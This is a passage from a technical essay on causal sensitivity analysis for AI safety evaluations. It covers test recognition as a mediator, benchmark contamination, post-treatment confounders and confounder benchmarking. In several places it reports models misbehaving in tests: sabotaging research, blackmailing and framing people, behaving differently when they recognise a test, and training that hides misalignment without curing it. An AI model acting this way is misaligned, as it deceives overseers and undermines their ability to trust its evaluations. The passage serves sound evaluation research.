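When both versions answer every prompt, obviousness affects M and Y but not T, and training does not alter it, so ρ can represent it. But any value of ρ applies only to the distribution from which the evaluation's prompts come.

In the first section's invented evaluation, ρ was −0.40 if obviousness alone linked the two scores. Suppose another developer tests the same two models on a more uniform benchmark, where the standard deviation of obviousness is half as large. The variance that obviousness contributes falls from 2.56 to 0.64 for recognition and from 1 to 0.25 for harm. If everything else stays the same, ρ becomes −0.4/√(2.08 × 3.25) = −0.15, even though no arrow in the graph has changed strength. Anyone arguing that hidden causes are too weak to matter therefore has to argue it for a particular set of prompts.

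A characteristic that all the prompts share adds nothing to ρ, because it cannot make the two scores vary together. But the result may not hold for prompts without that characteristic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives an AI the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An evaluation that used a single name throughout would measure only the rate for that name, and no value of ρ would help estimate the rate for another.

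If raters score both the test prompts and a sample of real users' prompts for obviousness, the developer can weight the test results to match ordinary use more closely, although weighting cannot account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the test.

### Prompts on which an earlier model failed

Ordinary prompts rarely draw harmful answers, so a developer may collect prompts that drew them from an earlier model. If that model is the untrained version, the developer has chosen the prompts using answers from one of the models being compared.

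Suppose training has no effect, so the trained and untrained versions both comply 60% of the time with half of the candidate prompts and 20% of the time with the other half. The developer sends each candidate to the untrained version once and keeps the ones that drew compliance. Three quarters of these come from the riskier half, so the trained version complies with 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of them. If the developer reuses the answers from the selection run, the untrained version's rate is 100%, and training seems to halve compliance. Varying ρ cannot correct this, because the error is in the total effect. Running the untrained version again on the selected prompts does correct it, since it then also complies with 50% of them.

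Sampling new answers is not enough if the model fails on the same prompts each time. Suppose the untrained version always complies with a fixed 40% of the candidate prompts, and the trained version always complies with another fixed 40%, unrelated to the first. On the prompts that the untrained version failed, compliance falls from 100% to 40% however often the developer repeats the test. Training did have that effect on those prompts, but compliance across all the candidates is still 40%. ρ keeps its meaning here, but for a prompt distribution on which the training looks much better than it is.

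Selection also changes how the prompts' characteristics are related. An obvious request needs some other feature to get past the untrained version, such as a persuasive cover story. Obvious prompts among the failures will therefore tend to have better cover stories than the other failures, even if obviousness and the quality of the cover story were unrelated among the candidates. This is another case of collider bias, and it can change both the size and the sign of ρ.

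A developer can avoid these problems by choosing prompts without using either version's answers, for example by sampling the candidates at random or collecting the failures of an unrelated model. If, after the test, the developer filters out responses that show test recognition, deleting them separately for each version leaves the two versions with different prompts, so T is no longer unrelated to obviousness. Deleting a prompt for both versions keeps the pairing and changes only the prompt distribution.

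### Comparing the versions within each prompt

Because both versions answer each prompt, the developer can remove many prompt characteristics without measuring them. For prompt i, split the errors in the linear model into two parts:

M = α2 + β2T + aᵢ + e2

Y = α3 + β3T + γM + bᵢ + e3

Here aᵢ and bᵢ contain everything about the prompt that shifts recognition and harm by the same amount in both versions. The remainders e2 and e3 vary from response to response. Subtracting the untrained version's scores from the trained version's gives

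ΔM = β2 + Δe2

ΔY = β3 + γΔM + Δe3

Both aᵢ and bᵢ cancel. The developer regresses the change in harm on the change in recognition, with one observation per prompt. If Δe2 and Δe3 are unrelated, the slope is γ and the intercept is the direct effect, which is the expected change in harm on a prompt where recognition did not change. If they may be related, the formula for ρ still applies, with ρ as the correlation between Δe2 and Δe3.

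In the running example, with the same split of variation between and within prompts as before, the two analyses compare as follows:

| | All responses | Changes within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect at ρ = 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Its break point | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Direct effect at ρ = 0 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Its break point | +0.46 | +0.58 |

The claim that training helps without recognition is now better supported, because the estimate is larger and its break point is further from zero. However, the two break points refer to different errors. A sceptic who wants to reach +0.58 can no longer cite any characteristic of the prompts that affects both versions equally.

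Subtraction does not remove causes that vary from answer to answer or that act more strongly on one version. For example, safety training might teach a model to refuse flagrant requests in particular. Suppose a prompt that is one standard deviation more obvious scores 0.8 units higher on recognition in the trained version and 0.4 higher in the untrained one. It also scores 0.6 units lower on harm in the trained version and 0.2 lower in the untrained one. After subtraction, the recognition difference is still 0.4 units higher and the harm difference 0.4 lower. If Δe2 has a variance of 1 and recognition has no effect on harm, the slope is −0.16/1.16 = −0.14, giving a false indirect effect of −0.07.

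Pairing can also reveal the missing term Y(1, M(0)) for some prompts, if recognition is yes or no and each version gives one fixed answer per prompt, which requires turning off the randomness in how a model samples its words. When both versions show recognition, or neither does, the trained version's recognition is the same as it would have been without training, so its actual answer is Y(1, M(0)), whatever the hidden causes are. Imai and colleagues discuss a proposal by Rubin to define the direct effect only for units like these. In studies of people, researchers can't identify these units because they can't observe the same person's mediator both with and without the treatment, but pairing lets evaluators observe both for each prompt.

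Take the compliance evaluation from the section on yes-or-no behaviours, and assume that training only ever adds recognition. Neither version shows recognition on 60% of the prompts, both do on 20%, and only the trained version does on the remaining 20%. The trained version complies with 24% of the prompts that neither version recognises and, let us say, 4% of those that both recognise. In the worst case, it would have complied with every one of the remaining prompts if it had not recognised them. Its compliance with recognition at the untrained level would then be

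0.6 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.2 × 100% = 35.2%

This is still below the untrained version's 40%, so the direct effect is a fall of at least 4.8 percentage points, however strong the confounding. As a ratio, the upper limit is 0.88, compared with 1.86 for the parameter-free limits that ignore the pairing. The guarantee covers only recognition that the grader can see in the text. It also suits only a coarse mediator because, as Imai and colleagues point out, the share of units with an unchanged mediator can be practically zero when the mediator is continuous.

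### How test material reaches training data

Contamination is the presence of evaluation material, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes. Developers may scrape a benchmark's files from the web, scrape blog posts and worked solutions that preserve the structure of its problems, fine-tune on question-and-answer sets that resemble it, or deliberately include its items to raise a score. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), keeping a benchmark behind a login does not fully protect it, because the material can still arrive indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's outputs. The same paper cites audits that flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks.

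Those audits mostly concern tests of capability. No published study appears to have measured how much of the common safety benchmarks has entered training data, but overlap between benchmarks suggests that keeping them out would be difficult. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) removed near-identical prompts that appeared in both HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests, before taking 50 prompts from each. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on the other may therefore be testing partly on training data.

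Finding a prompt in the training data does not show that it changed the model's behaviour. Even when contamination is deliberate, the size of its effect varies widely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small open model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another.

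### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) treats contamination as an intervention and measures its effect directly. Singh built 2,048 task families, each a small programming problem with a gap to fill. Each problem gives the model a meaningless key and four candidate values. Only a private table shows which value belongs to the key, so a model that has not been exposed to the table can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh ran the finished program with each of the four values and kept only families in which one value passed every hidden check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

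The next step was to split the families into two balanced halves and train two adapters, small sets of weights added to a model. Each adapter learned the private answers for a different half, with each training record appearing 32 times. Every family therefore has one result from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not, and both adapters had the same amount of training. The difficulty of the task cancels when the two results are compared, as aᵢ and bᵢ do above.

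Singh repeated this with two models and two programming languages, for a total of 589,824 answers. The effects, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Effect of exposure (95% interval) | Effect on paraphrased tasks | Effect on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | +3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | +7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | +7.50 | +2.80 |
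| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | +10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | +4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | +4.09 | +4.51 |

The restructured tasks have new names for tables, columns or data fields but the same logic. All eight intervals for the reworded and restructured tasks exclude zero. A developer who searches the training data only for exact copies of the test prompts could therefore miss contamination that affects the scores.

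The experiment measured accuracy on programming tasks, not refusals, harm or test recognition, so its figures cannot serve as estimates for a safety benchmark. The figures also come from heavy, deliberate exposure after pretraining, and they depend partly on how strongly Singh set the adapters to act. The experiment used one adapter per half for each combination of model and language, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

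The design would suit safety prompts well. If a developer leaked each half of a set of prompts to a different copy of a model and graded both recognition and harm, the experiment would measure the effects of contamination on both M and Y.

### Contamination that both versions inherit

If test prompts leaked into the pretraining data, both the trained and untrained versions were exposed to them. Contamination then comes before T and affects both M and Y, as obviousness does, so ρ can represent it. The sign of ρ depends on what leaked. If the leaked text identifies a prompt as a test and shows a refusal, it would raise recognition and lower harm, making ρ negative. If it identifies the test but gives a harmful answer, it could raise both. That would make ρ positive, the direction that threatens the claim of a direct benefit.

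A leak must have large effects to matter much by this route. In the running example, suppose half of the prompts leaked and contamination is the only hidden cause. Leaked prompts would have to differ from clean ones by about 1.1 standard deviations in both scores to produce the indirect break point of −0.30. If only a tenth leaked, the difference would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations. If every prompt leaked, contamination would not vary between prompts and so would add nothing to ρ, but the estimated effects might hold only for leaked prompts.

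Comparing the two versions of a model on the same prompts removes any effect of contamination that is equal in both. But some effects may appear only after safety training. In an experiment by Anthropic, two models that had identical alignment fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on between pretraining and fine-tuning. Similarly, a leaked discussion of a benchmark might have little effect on a base model but change how safety training affects it, and subtracting one version's score from the other's would not remove that difference.

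Timing can rule out this kind of contamination. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test scenarios. Developers whose models finished pretraining after publication can write new prompts once the pretraining data is final and keep them private.

### Contamination that arrives with the safety training

The safety training itself may contain material that resembles the test. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately trained on such material. Their test placed a model in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had found such misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models, so this was also a test that an earlier model had failed. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI resisted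 the temptation.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of these scenarios | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the misaligned act | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on data close to the test did not reduce misalignment in the same way on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They had more success with a dataset in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data reached the same low rate on the test, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the broad audit.

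The fall from 22% to about 1% is a real effect of training on these scenarios, since the comparison starts from one model. An analyst with only the test results could not have known that the effect would fail to carry over. Testing on a second prompt distribution showed this, which sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding is not designed to do.

Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts is harder. Let L be the trained model's familiarity with the test. Training causes L, so the graph has an arrow from T to L. If familiarity affects harm but not recognition, it is part of the direct effect, where remembered answers look like sound behaviour. If it affects harm only through recognition, it belongs to the indirect effect. If it affects recognition and harm separately, it is a post-treatment confounder, a common cause of M and Y that T itself changes. Kutasov and colleagues did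 not report recognition in these experiments, so their results cannot distinguish the three cases. They mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models trained on scenarios of this kind. The first section described how features related to fake or suspicious content grew in the same model during alignment training. Both facts are consistent with a post-treatment confounder, but also with other explanations.

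Imai and colleagues explicitly exclude post-treatment confounders from their method. To see what can go wrong, suppose half of the test prompts have near copies in the safety data. On these prompts, training raises recognition by 1 unit, and each unit of recognition lowers harm by 0.8, because the model has learned how to behave in this test. On the other prompts, training changes nothing and recognition has no effect. Averaged over all prompts, recognition rises by 0.50 and harm falls by 0.40, entirely because of recognition. These are the same average changes as in the running example.

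If recognition is measured from the untrained version's average and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1, the regression slope of harm on recognition within the trained version is −0.48. The developer would report an indirect effect of −0.24 and a direct effect of −0.16, although the true direct effect is zero. Entering the correct error correlation, which is −0.20 in the trained version, makes the estimates worse, changing the indirect and direct effects to −0.20 each.

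The formula fails because it multiplies the average rise in recognition, 0.5, by the average effect of recognition, −0.4, even though the rise and the effect occur on the same prompts. If recognition had the same effect on every prompt, the formula would be correct at the trained version's ρ. A cause that precedes training can create the same problem, but contamination from the safety data makes it especially likely because only the trained version learned from that data.

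### Methods for post-treatment confounders

Unlike most researchers, the developer has access to the safety data and can search it for near copies of each prompt. Having a near copy is a fixed property of the prompt, so it can be included in the covariates X. In the example, analysing the two groups of prompts separately gives an indirect effect of −0.80 for prompts with near copies and zero for the rest, which correctly averages to −0.40. This works only if the search finds paraphrases as well as exact copies, and if familiarity does not carry over to prompts without a copy. Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios resembled the whole test in structure, so no part of the test could have served as an uncontaminated group.

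Measuring L is not enough in general. Imai and colleagues note that even complete data on a post-treatment confounder does not identify the direct and indirect effects without a further assumption. Robins proposed one, that

Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the same for every m

Training must therefore reduce harm by the same amount whether or not the model recognises a test, and this does not hold in the example above. Imai and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". Imai and Yamamoto (2012), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, relax it by letting the effect of training depend on the level of recognition, to the same degree for every unit. They then examine how the results change if the degree varies between units. Their method requires data on L and a linear model.

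*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, a simulation study, recommends sequential g-estimation when L is measured and the effects are linear. The analyst first estimates γ, the effect of recognition (M) on harm, in a regression that includes T and L. The analyst then subtracts γM from each harm score and regresses the remainder on T alone. The slope is the direct effect, including any part that runs through familiarity but not through recognition. In its simple form, this method assumes that recognition has the same effect at every level of familiarity. In the simulations, leaving out the confounders biased every method tested, especially when the confounders were post-treatment.

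Another approach treats L as a mediator in its own right. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes a split of the total effect into three parts. For safety training, they would be

- the effect through familiarity, including any that familiarity has by changing recognition
- the effect through recognition but not through familiarity
- everything else.

A developer deciding whether to release a model would want the last of these, because ordinary users don't benefit from the model remembering or recognising tests. It requires more assumptions, including that no hidden cause links any two of familiarity, recognition and harm.

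Interventional effects replace M(0), the recognition that a particular prompt would have produced in the untrained version, with a random draw from that version's scores on prompts with the same covariates. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains that these effects can be identified when the data include a post-treatment confounder, whereas the ordinary effects generally cannot. But they measure something slightly different. In the example with near copies, the interventional indirect effect is −0.20 and the direct effect is zero, so they sum to only half of the 0.40 improvement, because random draws do not preserve the match between the prompts on which recognition rises and those on which it matters.

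Interventional effects also do not protect against unmeasured confounders. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean panel data, had no data on disease severity. It acknowledges that the interventional definition stays meaningful without this variable but "does not adjust" for it.

VanderWeele and Chiba (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*, offer a method for when L is unmeasured. It assumes that T is as good as random but requires no model of the confounder. For each level m of the mediator, the analyst chooses a value for

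d(m) = E[Y(1, m) | T = 1, M = m] − E[Y(1, m) | T = 0, M = m]

This compares two groups of units, those that reached level m with the treatment and those that reached it without, and asks how their outcomes would differ if both groups had the treatment and the mediator stayed at m. The bias is the average of d(m), weighted by how common each level is without the treatment:

Γ = Σ d(m) × P(M = m | T = 0)

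The true direct effect is the estimate minus Γ, and the true indirect effect is the estimate plus Γ.

In the compliance evaluation, the estimated direct effect was −20 percentage points and the indirect effect was −4. Suppose training mainly raised recognition on prompts where the trained version would otherwise have complied. Then the prompts on which the untrained version showed no recognition would be riskier than those on which the trained version showed none, so d is negative for responses without recognition. If the developer sets d at −5 points for those responses and −10 for responses with recognition, then Γ = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6, and the direct effect becomes −14 and the indirect effect −10.

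VanderWeele and Chiba apply the method to a trial of a care programme for depression in older patients, with adherence to antidepressants as the mediator. The estimated direct effect on a depression score was −2.66 points, and the indirect effect was −0.49. Patients who take their medicine without the programme's help may be healthier to begin with, so VanderWeele and Chiba try d = 1 for patients who adhered and 0.5 for those who did not. As 45% of the control group adhered, Γ is 0.725. The direct effect grows to −3.39, and the indirect effect changes sign to +0.24. They consider that result unlikely and suspect that the values are too extreme. With values half as large, the indirect effect is −0.13. To remove the direct effect, d would have to be −2.66 for both groups, about two thirds of a standard deviation of the depression score.

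The paper acknowledges that d(m) is not easy to interpret. It also needs a separate value for each level of the mediator, so a recognition score from 0 to 10 would require eleven. When the mediator is yes-or-no and the answers are fixed, the worst-case calculation from paired prompts avoids the problem because it holds for hidden causes of any kind, including those that training changes. The calculation gives only a limit, but the developer does not have to guess anything.

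### Contamination in only some released models

When an outside researcher compares models from different companies, contamination may be correlated with safety training. A company that invests heavily in safety might also train on more public safety data, including benchmark prompts. Its data policy would then have arrows to T, M and Y. ρ alone cannot represent such a cause, so the analysis needs one of the multi-parameter methods from the previous section.

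Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data included benchmark data. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented French and English models, notes that when training data is closed, outsiders have to take the developers' word for what it contains. The Gaperon team also trained a deliberately contaminated variant, first on 400 billion tokens that included benchmarks' training sets and then on 100 billion that included their test sets. It matched the scores of the best comparable models without greatly exceeding them. The team stresses that this does not imply that the other models were contaminated. But it does mean that a model can be contaminated without scoring implausibly high, so researchers can't use unremarkable scores as evidence that the models in a comparison are clean.

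Giving every model new private prompts removes the direct advantage of having seen the test, but other differences between companies remain. LeakScale's results on reworded tasks suggest that the new prompts should be more than paraphrases of public ones.

### Which hidden causes ρ can represent

| Hidden cause | Place in the causal graph | Is ρ interpretable? | Design that removes or limits it |
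|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt characteristic with equal effects on both versions, same prompts for both | Arrows to M and Y | Yes, for that prompt distribution | Comparison within prompts, or ratings of the prompts |
| Test prompts in shared pretraining data, with equal effects on both versions | Arrows to M and Y | Yes, for that prompt distribution | Comparison within prompts, or new private prompts |
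| State that varies between answers and that training does not change | Arrows to M and Y | Yes | Setting the mediator by experiment |
| Prompt characteristic or shared contamination that acts more strongly on one version | Arrows to M and Y, with strengths that depend on T | With limits: ρ can differ between versions, and the formula can fail if the effect of recognition varies between prompts | Ratings or overlap checks as covariates |
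| Prompts chosen from the untrained version's failures, with new answers from both versions | Selection depends on the untrained version's behaviour | With limits: only for prompts of that kind | Prompts chosen without either version's answers |
| The same prompts, with the answers from the selection run reused | Selection bias in the total effect | No | New answers from the untrained version |
| Test material in the safety data that affects both M and Y | Arrow from T, arrows to M and Y | No, except on prompts that the material did not affect | Removing the material and retraining, or separate analysis of unaffected prompts |
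| Contamination in only some released models, related to their safety training | Arrows to M and Y, and a shared cause with T | No | Training one base model with and without the intervention, on the same clean data |

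## Deciding how strong a confounder is plausible

In the running example, the indirect effect disappears at ρ = −0.30 and the direct effect at ρ = +0.46. These figures are of little use without an argument about whether unmeasured confounders that strong are likely. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes judging this as the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis. Analysts usually approach it by benchmarking, which means using a measured covariate to judge how strong an unmeasured one might be.

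### Benchmarking with properties of the prompts

The analyst drops one measured covariate from the regressions, computes how strongly it relates to the mediator and the outcome, and judges whether an unmeasured cause could be as strongly related to both. In a model evaluation, four properties of a prompt are easy to record and could affect both recognition and harm: its category (such as fraud or weapons), its length, its language and how explicit the harm is. Explicitness is the part of obviousness that raters can judge most easily.

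Suppose the developer includes all four in both regressions, and the running example's figures describe what is left. The unexplained part of each score then has a variance of 1, and r is −0.30. Without explicitness, the unexplained variance rises to 1.25 for recognition and 1.11 for harm. A hidden cause that was equally strong, but unrelated to explicitness, would therefore account for 0.25 of the 1.00 still unexplained in recognition and 0.11 of the 1.00 in harm. More explicit prompts draw more recognition and less harm, so a hidden cause of this kind would produce

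ρ = −√(0.25 × 0.11) = −0.17

The same calculation for the other covariates gives:

| Covariate | Share for recognition | Share for harm | Direction of the two effects | ρ from an equally strong hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 25% | 11% | Opposite | −0.17 |
| Category | 6% | 18% | Varies by category | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| Length | 9% | 4% | Same | +0.06 |
| Language | 2% | 3% | Opposite | −0.02 |

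To reach −0.30, a hidden cause would need shares 1.8 times those of explicitness, or 45% for recognition and 20% for harm. Zhang and Ding suggest reporting this kind of minimum relative strength. The developer can then argue that the raters have already scored the property most likely to matter, and that it is hard to name a separate property nearly twice as strong.

These shares apply to the indirect effect's break point, where recognition has no effect on harm. At the direct effect's break point, each unit of recognition lowers harm by 0.8, so the developer should benchmark with harm plus 0.8 times recognition, which removes that assumed effect. Length is the relevant covariate because it raises both scores. A hidden cause as strong as length would give ρ = +0.12 there, and it would need to be 3.8 times as strong to reach +0.46. If the release decision requires a direct improvement of at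 least 0.10, a hidden cause 2.6 times as strong as length is enough to defeat the claim.

There may also be several hidden causes. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) therefore leaves out several covariates at a time and averages the result over sets of the same size. If the four covariates in the example are unrelated to one another, they jointly account for 0.42 units of variance in recognition and 0.36 in harm. A hidden group that strong could push ρ to −0.39, enough to remove the indirect effect, but only if all its members moved the two scores in opposite directions. The effects of the four measured covariates partly cancel. If the effects of a hidden group cancelled to the same degree, ρ would be between −0.24 and −0.03.

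For comparisons of released models, the *Difference-in-Differences* paper uses changes in earlier periods as a benchmark. In the example of the two companies, the adopter's harm score fell by 1 point more than the other company's. If the gap between them had already narrowed by half a point between two earlier releases, before either company used the training, a hidden change of that size could account for half of the estimate.

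### A benchmark in commercial use

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at the travel company Booking.com used the method. They wanted to know whether buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. Loyal customers might do both, and the company had no direct measure of loyalty. Before estimating anything, the analysts wrote down their hypotheses and definitions and drew causal graphs to find the likely confounders. They chose membership of the company's loyalty scheme as the benchmark because it resembles loyalty.

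The published figures come from simulated data, so the true effect is known to be 0.070 extra bookings. The estimate was 0.123, with a robustness value of 5.4%, or 4.8% allowing for sampling error. Membership explained 11% of the remaining variation in later bookings, but only 0.3% on the corresponding measure for buying an extra. A hidden cause as strong as membership would reduce the estimate to no less than 0.084, and the lower confidence limit to no less than 0.071. The benchmark correctly supported a positive effect, but the true effect was slightly below even that lower confidence limit.

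The analysts also tried a harsher benchmark on the company's real data, made up of all their measures related to loyalty, and the lower bound became negative. They judged a hidden cause that strong implausible and kept the conclusion that the effect was positive. Someone who disagreed with that judgement could reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

### How benchmarks mislead

Measured covariates may not resemble unmeasured ones. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that benchmarks cannot rule out confounding, and finds them most useful when researchers already know what kinds of covariate matter. In a safety evaluation, the strength of four prompt properties does not indicate the strength of a hidden decision to refuse, which varies between answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers within prompts makes this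 worse, because the prompt properties it cancels can no longer serve as benchmarks for the remaining confounding.

A careless calculation can also understate the threat. Explicitness explains 0.25 of 1.25, or 20%, of the variance in recognition that the other covariates leave unexplained, and 10% of the variance in harm. Using those percentages directly would give ρ = −0.14 instead of −0.17, and the developer would conclude that a hidden cause has to be 2.1 times as strong as explicitness, instead of 1.8 times. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) demonstrates the problem in a simulation where the hidden covariate is identical to the measured one. The informal benchmark still underestimated both of the paper's sensitivity parameters, one of them drastically, while a formal benchmark recovered the right values. A developer who adds recognition to the regression for harm before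 computing the shares makes a further error, because training and explicitness both affect recognition.

A break point also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for. If the developer had not collected the explicitness ratings, r would have been −0.40. The indirect effect would then have looked harder to explain away than it does at −0.30, even though the analysis would have omitted its most important confounder. Break points from two evaluations therefore can't be safely compared unless both adjusted for similar variables.

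Adjusting for a covariate that affects only the exposure can increase the bias from a hidden cause (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019, *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*). When the exposure is test recognition, an example would be a formatting quirk that makes a prompt look like a benchmark but has no other effect on harm. Adjusting for the quirk removes variation in recognition that is unrelated to the hidden cause, so the hidden cause accounts for a larger share of what remains.

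### Two studies with the same robustness value

*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) constructs two studies of 1,000 observations that look equally robust, with estimated effects of 3.48 and 3.32 and robustness values of 0.833 and 0.838. Both adjust for a covariate X that is an imperfect proxy for a hidden cause U. X predicts the exposure much more closely in one study, and that study is more vulnerable to confounding by whatever part of U the proxy misses.

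To show why, they write the proxy as X = U + error and assume that the error is unrelated to the exposure, A. In a linear regression of Y on A and X, the bias in the estimated effect is then

(effect of U on Y) × (variance of the proxy's error) × (slope of A on X) / (variance of A that X leaves unexplained)

The last two terms come from the data. If the slope increases while the unexplained variance stays the same, the bias also increases. The robustness value does not reflect this, because it depends only on the t-value of the estimated effect and the degrees of freedom.

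Dalal and colleagues apply the formula to smoking and lung cancer, using income relative to the poverty line (the poverty index) as a proxy for social position. In American survey data, smoking was easier to predict from age, race, education and income in 2015–16 than in 1971–74. The chance that a model ranks a random smoker above a random non-smoker rose from 0.61 to 0.70 for men and from 0.65 to about 0.70 for women. The slope on the poverty index also grew, while the unexplained variance in smoking hardly changed. The two surveys seem to have recorded the index in different units, which exaggerates the published difference in slopes, but the intervals still do not overlap after multiplying the early figures by 100. An estimate from recent data would therefore be more sensitive to the part of social position that income does not capture.

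When both versions answer the same prompts, training is unrelated to any rating of the prompts, so this problem does not bias the total effect. It does bias the estimated effect of recognition on harm, because there recognition is the exposure. Suppose each unit of true obviousness lowers harm by 0.4, and the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If recognition rises by 0.3 for each unit of *rated* obviousness and has an unexplained variance of 1, the estimated effect of recognition is too negative by 0.06. If recognition rises by 0.6, the bias doubles to 0.12. Averaging the ratings of four independent raters would quarter the error variance and shrink the bias by more than half.

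### A test against an experiment

Researchers can seldom check whether a sensitivity analysis correctly indicated a risk of bias. Young and Dillon (2026) could do so in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* because Microsoft released a Windows feature in two ways at once. The company turned it on for a random subset of one group of devices and let users in a similar group choose whether to turn it on. Estimates from the second group, which rely on the kind of data researchers usually have, can therefore be compared with the true effect from the first.

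Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effect on two outcomes: a general measure of performance and the specific problem or behaviour the feature targeted (the company disguised the details). They then computed robustness values, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden cause's effect on uptake and its effect on the outcome. Their paper calls this correlation ρ, but it is a different quantity from the error correlation ρ in the mediation analysis.

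| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from volunteers | Matched the experiment | A fall of 54%, against a true 43% |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |
| Verdict of the sensitivity analysis | Fragile | Robust |

A robustness value measures only how strong a confounder would have to be to bring an estimated effect to zero, so it doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate. The sensitivity analysis flagged the estimate of the general effect, which was right, because the effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations and even a weak confounder could have produced it. The estimate of the targeted effect passed even though it was too large by a quarter, because no likely confounder would have removed so large an effect. Its direction was correct.

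The benchmarks did not fix this. For the general outcome, the strongest covariate was how much people used the device, with strengths of 2.3% for the outcome and 1.3% for uptake. Young and Dillon describe these as well above the robustness value of 1.31%, although the second is about equal to it, and conclude that a similar hidden cause could remove the effect. However, the correlation for device use was 0.10, not 0.5, and at that value the bias formula reduces the estimate by only about a quarter.

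The measured covariates barely predicted the targeted outcome, so Young and Dillon used the strength of device use for the other outcome as a benchmark. A hidden cause that strong would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, far less than the gap between the estimate and the experimental result. If confounding explains the gap, the real hidden cause biased the estimate roughly ten times as much as the benchmark suggested. The poor prediction was a warning that something important was missing, and they recommend checking for such poor prediction. They also recommend testing the estimate against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the treatment's cost. For a safety measure, that value is the improvement needed for release.

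### One dataset, several measures

*confoundvis* (Hait, 2026) presents software that runs several sensitivity analyses on the same data. Its main example has 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within a day of joining the study. After adjustment for the measured covariates, catheterized patients had 6.3 more deaths per 100 in the first 30 days than the others (95% interval 3.7 to 8.9).

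| Measure | What a hidden cause would need, or what would have to change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | Share of residual variance in both treatment and death that removes the estimate | 0.062 |
| Impact threshold | Product of its correlations with treatment and death that removes statistical significance | 0.039 |
| Replacement | Patients to swap for cases with no effect before significance disappears | 3,397 |
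| E-value | Risk ratio with both treatment and death that removes the estimate | 1.70 (1.47 for the interval) |
| Odds ratio with death, if 40% of catheterized and 20% of other patients have the hidden cause | Enough to remove the estimate | 6.37 |
| The same | Enough to reduce it to 2 deaths per 100 | 3.39 |

The same result might seem fragile to someone who read only the robustness value, 6.2%, and solid to someone who read only the replacement figure, which amounts to 59% of the patients. Hait declines to rank the measures because they are on different scales, and the software prints each one with its meaning. A developer who computes several measures should report them all or choose one in advance.

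The required odds ratio also depends on how much of the effect the confounder must explain. A confounder with an odds ratio of 3.39 would reduce the effect to 2 extra deaths per 100, the threshold Hait uses for illustration, while removing the effect entirely would require an odds ratio of 6.37. The assumed prevalences matter even more. If 30% of catheterized patients had the confounder instead of 40%, the required odds ratios would be about 14 and 700.

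Hait then uses the measured covariates as an informal benchmark. Among the yes-or-no covariates, a primary diagnosis of chronic lung disease would reduce the effect most. A hidden confounder just like it would reduce the effect to 5.8 extra deaths per 100, or to 5.3 if the logarithm of its odds ratio were doubled. On the impact scale, the strongest covariate reached 0.0098, a quarter of the threshold. The finding looks fairly robust by these standards, but Hait acknowledges that a hidden confounder could be stronger than any measured covariate.

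### The dispute over E-values

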